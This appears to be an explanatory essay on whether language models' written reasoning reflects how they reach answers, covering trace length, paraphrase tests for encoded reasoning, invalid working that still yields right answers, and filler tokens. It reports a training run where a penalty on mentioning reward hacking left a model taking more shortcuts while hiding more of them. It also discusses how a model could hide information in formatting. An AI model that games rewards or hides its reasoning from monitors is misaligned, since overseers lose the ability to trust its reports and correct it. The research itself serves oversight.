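The textbook would leave out the twenty minutes of work on the area, because readers can check the argument without it. Such solutions don't show what made the writer give up on a bad idea, so an imitator trained on them has to learn when to give up from somewhere else. Some human text must show people changing their minds, though, since Hu and colleagues cite evidence that models have an internal basis for backtracking before reinforcement learning.

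### Trace length and human solving time

Even if models often write far more than they need, their traces tend to be longer on problems that take people longer. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, a 2025 study by de Varda and colleagues, covered seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic, formal logic and syllogisms. It found correlations between 0.34 and 0.89 between trace length and the time people took. At those two extremes, trace length accounts for about 12% and 79% of the variation in people's average times.

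Part of such a correlation could come from reading, because a long question takes people more time whatever its difficulty. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controlled for question length in a test where people and models chose between possible explanations. The relationship was still clear for at least one model, GPT-OSS-120B.

The finding is evidence against any claim that models' reasoning is wholly unrelated to what humans find difficult. It doesn't contradict the evidence of overthinking, because a correlation doesn't depend on overall scale. A model that wrote fifty times as much as necessary on every problem would have the same correlation with human times as one that wrote only what was necessary.

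It is also weak evidence that models and people use the same method. A calculator that adds digit by digit and a person who counts on their fingers both take longer over larger numbers. De Varda and colleagues have replied to critics that a trace's length can predict human effort even if the trace isn't a faithful record of the model's thinking. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing a model's reasoning budget did not alter the correspondence, and points out that tokens are only a rough measure of computation.

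The correspondence was weaker on visual pattern puzzles, where *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models. People and models also differed in whether their longer attempts tended to succeed.

### Whether models succeed by trying everything

Long traces with many changes of direction suggest that the models may instead succeed by trying every possibility. A few competition problems are small enough for this. To find the smallest m for which m⁴ + 1 is divisible by 289, a solver could test 1, 2, 3 and so on, and would reach the answer, 110, after 110 short calculations. At 40 words each, these would fill 4,400 words, less than a typical successful AIME trace. In the attempt described earlier, though, Qwen3-8B used a theorem to narrow the search.

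Research problems offer a different test. Searching through cases can find a counterexample but, as the formula n² + n + 41 showed, it can't by itself prove a statement about infinitely many numbers. If models relied mainly on search, one might expect most of their results to be counterexamples.

In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. The most famous result of the following month was a proof. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked with internal Claude models to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

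This is only indirect evidence, because the form of a result does not show how anyone found it. Finding a counterexample can take as much insight as finding a proof. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, by the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), lists the first construction of a non-sofic group among OpenAI's earlier results. Such a group is infinite, and nobody could find one by checking a list. A proof can also depend on a large search, as the computer proof of the four-colour theorem did.

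The number of tokens used is more informative. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's October results took between 1 and 20 million tokens. At 20 tokens per case, as in the earlier example of the courier's parcels, 20 million tokens are enough for a million cases. That is a tiny search by the standards of research mathematics, so checking every case in prose can't explain many of the results. The estimate does not rule out search by programs, which can test far more cases without using more tokens.

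A full record of the attempts would settle the matter, but OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the work for only ten of the 372 results. The model attempted about 4,000 problems in all, and its failures, like the students' twenty minutes of area calculations, do not appear in the published proofs.

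## Rewriting a model's scratch work to see what it carries

Researchers can test whether a model gets its answers from the steps it wrote down by changing those steps and measuring what happens to the answers. Even a complete record of the model's attempts would not settle this. When a person multiplies long numbers on paper, the total comes from the written rows, so it would be wrong if someone secretly changed a digit in one of them. But a pupil who copied the answer from a neighbour could still give it after losing the whole page of work.

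### Ten thousand reworded solutions

A chain of thought could help a model in ways a reader would not notice. Suppose a model writes a numbered list when some quantity is even and a bulleted list when it is odd, then refers back to the format later. Each list stores one bit of information that is not in the words. Researchers call this encoded reasoning. A model that relied on it heavily could write what looks like ordinary mathematics while using the formatting for much of its actual reasoning.

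In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, Roger (2025) looked for encoded reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model:

1. Collect 10,000 traces in which an early version of the model solved a mathematics problem correctly.
2. Have an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reword them in a standard style.
3. Take the base model, which had not yet learned to reason at length, and train one copy on the original traces and another on the reworded ones.
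4. Compare the two copies on 1,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions.

The scores were very close, which suggests that the formatting did not carry much of the reasoning. If it had, the copy trained on reworded traces should have done clearly worse. Roger's later estimates imply a gap of about 1.4 percentage points, and chance alone makes each score uncertain by about one point. Removing the written reasoning lowered the score by more than 50 points. Roger also trained a smaller model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, and it did no better than when it answered immediately, so the models evidently needed text about the problem rather than just extra tokens.

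The rewording did not always keep the meaning. One question asked for the cosecant of 330 degrees. The original trace reached the right answer, −2, and then double-checked it. The reworded version began some of these checks with "This is wrong", although there was no error. The copy trained on such text learned to write the same words after correct lines. Its overall score barely dropped, so such remarks apparently don't have to be true for the working around them to be useful.

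Roger guessed that the rewording broke at least a fifth of any links between format and content. If so, encoded reasoning could have added at most about five times the gap, or 7 points. This limit is only rough, because a small amount of visible reasoning might account for most of the 50 points.

### What rewording cannot detect

A paraphrase keeps the original's choice of what to discuss, so a model could hide information in that choice. If it had already settled on an answer, it could mention only the considerations that favour that answer, and a faithful paraphrase would do the same. A perfectly regular rewording could also preserve a code. For example, if a model encoded a message in which lists it numbered and which it bulleted, swapping the two formats throughout would leave the message readable. Roger added some randomness to the rewording to make it less likely that a code would survive.

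Mathematics may also be an easy case. One commenter pointed out that a model has little reason to compress its reasoning into a code unless training penalises length, but did not know whether Claude's training had done so. The result may therefore not apply to models trained to keep their reasoning short.

The test also measures what a new copy can learn from the traces, which is not quite the same as how the original model uses its own notes. A more direct test would reword each passage as the model writes it, so the model reads back only the reworded version. Roger tried this briefly, but asking the model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks lowered its accuracy by 7% before any rewording, so a further drop would have been hard to interpret.

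The test also does not show that a trace is complete. When Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 questions with hints about the answers, the models did not reliably acknowledge the hints they used.

### Right answers after wrong steps

Software can't easily check mathematical working written in ordinary prose. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, therefore used iGSM, a supply of computer-generated problems in the style of grade-school mathematics. The program that writes each problem also records which quantities every step should use. One problem, slightly simplified, goes like this:

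- Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, so 21.
- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees, so also 21.
- How many organs are there in the salt marsh?

The numbers wrap around at 23, as hours do at 12 on a clock. Adding 21 glands and 18 ilea gives 39, which becomes 16 organs per manatee. Multiplying 16 by 21 manatees gives 336, which becomes 14. Suppose a model instead adds the number of manatees, also 21, to the 18 ilea. It still gets 16 and the right final answer, but the checking software rejects the trace because the step used the wrong quantity.

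The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters on problems that needed up to 15 operations. The working in its training data was all correct and had no unnecessary steps. They then tested it on 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty, including levels harder than any in its training.

| Operations needed | Answers right | Right answers with invalid working | Invalid only when compared with the problem |
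|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 20 of 4,047 (0.5%) | 19 |
| 20 | 83.3% | 256 of 3,410 (7.5%) | 200 |
| 23 | 58.0% | 750 of 2,376 (31.6%) | 384 |

The last column counts invalid traces with correct arithmetic and properly defined quantities, so someone who read only the working would find no fault in them. Most of the other invalid traces at the hardest level were so badly formed that the software could not read them.

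Some of these right answers were probably luck. Always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time, because a zero anywhere in a chain of multiplications makes the final answer zero. But at the hardest level, about 30% of the attempts that went wrong somewhere still ended with the right answer. When the right answer wasn't luck, an error may have cancelled out, as in the manatee example, or the network may have found the answer without relying on the faulty step. The percentages alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

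Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying the figures directly to commercial models, which are far larger and learn from much more varied text. Conditions were unusually good for their model, which had seen only valid working and had no incentive to conceal anything. Its traces became unreliable as problems grew longer than those in its training, which is where people would most want to rely on them.

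### Scrambled and borrowed working

The researchers next spoiled the training examples in different ways. Some models learned from problems paired with the working for a different problem, and others from working in which the tokens of the opening sentences had been shuffled. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Working in the training examples | All levels up to 15 | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
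|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Taken from a different problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model with no written steps got most of the short problems right, much as a person can do small sums in their head. On problems with 15 operations, it got only a quarter right, while the model with correct written steps got nearly all of them right. So on long problems, written steps help this kind of model roughly as paper helps a person.

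The models did slightly worse with borrowed scratch work than with none. They must have solved the short problems inside the network and written out steps that contributed nothing to their answers.

Scrambled working is harder to interpret. None of those traces passed the check, yet the model with 30% of its working scrambled solved three times as many of the 15-operation problems as the model with no working. The scrambled part still contained the names and values from the original sentences, and the later sentences were intact. The result therefore shows that working can help without being a valid argument, but it doesn't show that a model can reason in complete nonsense.

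A tidy trace can also give a misleading impression of planning. Earlier researchers noticed that models trained on iGSM calculate only the quantities they need, and took this as a sign that the models plan ahead. In the new experiments, 99.9% of the standard model's traces for 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 40% for a model whose training examples calculated every quantity in the problem. The standard model had therefore learned much of its tidiness from its examples. When the researchers kept the text of a 20-operation problem but asked about a different quantity, the standard model sometimes calculated quantities that only the original question required. This happened in 3.7% of its right answers, compared with 0.4% for the original questions.

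### A person with bad notes

People's notes can also be wrong when their thinking is sound. A pupil who has to add 5 and 3 and double the result may write 5 + 3 = 8 × 2 = 16. This is false as written, since 5 + 3 is not 16, but the pupil calculated correctly. Someone else might write 45 instead of 54 and carry on correctly because they still remember the 54.

In both cases, working memory can make up for what is wrong on the page only when the problem is short. A person who wrote down a wrong digit in a forty-digit multiplication would have forgotten the right one long before reading it back. Similarly, useless working did the small models little harm on short problems but left them almost unable to solve long ones.

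A teacher who sees the pupil's false equation can ask what it means. A researcher can ask a model the same question, but its explanation is more generated text and may be no more reliable than the trace. People's accounts of their own thinking can also be unreliable, so in both cases it is more informative to set another problem in which the suspected mistake would change the answer.

### A penalty that changed the wording

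Training can make a trace less informative even if the model's method stays the same. Developers have to watch for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

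Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results of this small run, which was not part of the training of any released model. The frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61%, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run.

If those features are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, the model took about 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. The number it didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459, and the number it mentioned fell from 888 to about 801. The 61% exaggerates how much went unrecorded, because it counts words, and the model still acknowledged most of its shortcuts. But anyone who judged the run by those words would have concluded that hacking was becoming rarer.

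In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the written reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the change in wording. It is less clear why shortcuts became more common, because a model may discover more of them during training anyway. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

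Some models can also change how they write their reasoning when asked. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability. The benchmark did not exist yet when the model came out.

### Wording that people cannot read

In 2025 Roger thought that all visible reasoning-model traces still looked very close to ordinary human reasoning, apart from occasional switches between languages. Later that year, other researchers saw signs of change. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, cite indications that some models have started to use shortcuts that are not ordinary language and that gain meaning through repeated use. They don't say how common this is. Such shorthand would be as hard for a person to check as Christiano's compact codes.

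Kempt and Lavie also cite an experiment in which meaningless filler tokens worked as well as written steps, on a task the model could not do without one or the other. In Roger's test, counting to 3,000 did not help. The type of problem may explain the difference. Each extra token lets the network do more calculations in parallel, which helps when the parts of a problem are independent. But most competition mathematics requires using the result of one step in the next, and filler can't store that result.

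A model could also do more of its work without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which generally means passing information through the same layers of a network several times before writing the next token. Such a model can complete more steps internally, so its trace could be readable and still leave out much of the work.

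### Whether written steps count as reasoning

Kempt and Lavie argue that imitating step-by-step reasoning can itself be reasoning. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and hold that behaviour alone can satisfy this definition. Unlike a parrot repeating phrases, a model that writes out steps, tests them and corrects its mistakes gains information from its own text. People also learn to reason partly by copying others, and often use methods whose principles they don't fully understand.

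Critics argue that people reason from expectations about what causes what, while a model has only patterns in its data. Kempt and Lavie accept that models lack common sense and experience of the world, and that this makes their reasoning brittle, but reply that most people don't work from first principles most of the time either. They also find it implausible, for many current cases, that a trace puts into words a deeper process of symbolic reasoning inside the network.

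Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, is among the best-known opponents of interpreting traces as thought. In the title of a 2026 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues tell researchers to "stop anthropomorphizing intermediate tokens". On this view, a trace is text that the model has been trained to produce because it helps in reaching answers, and its resemblance to human thinking is not evidence of how the model works. Puduppully and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion. They accept that correct working helped their model with long problems, and that a model may reason well internally while writing an invalid trace, but they object to treating the trace as a direct measurement of that reasoning.

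Much of this is compatible with Kempt and Lavie's position, because they call the writing itself reasoning and don't depend on it accurately reporting something else. The evidence on wrong steps comes closer to conflicting with their view. They expect one wrong step to spoil everything after it, as it would for a person who relied entirely on the page, but in the hardest iGSM problems many answers survived a wrong step. The paraphrase test is more favourable to them, since Claude's working stayed useful when the wording changed, as a person's would.

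Neither result can show how a model reached one particular answer. To find that out, researchers have to change a step in the model's working and see what follows. In the manatee problem, they could replace 18 with 17 and let the model continue. If the model used its notes, its final answer would change from 14 to 16. If it still answered 14, it must have got the number from somewhere else, perhaps by going back to the original problem.
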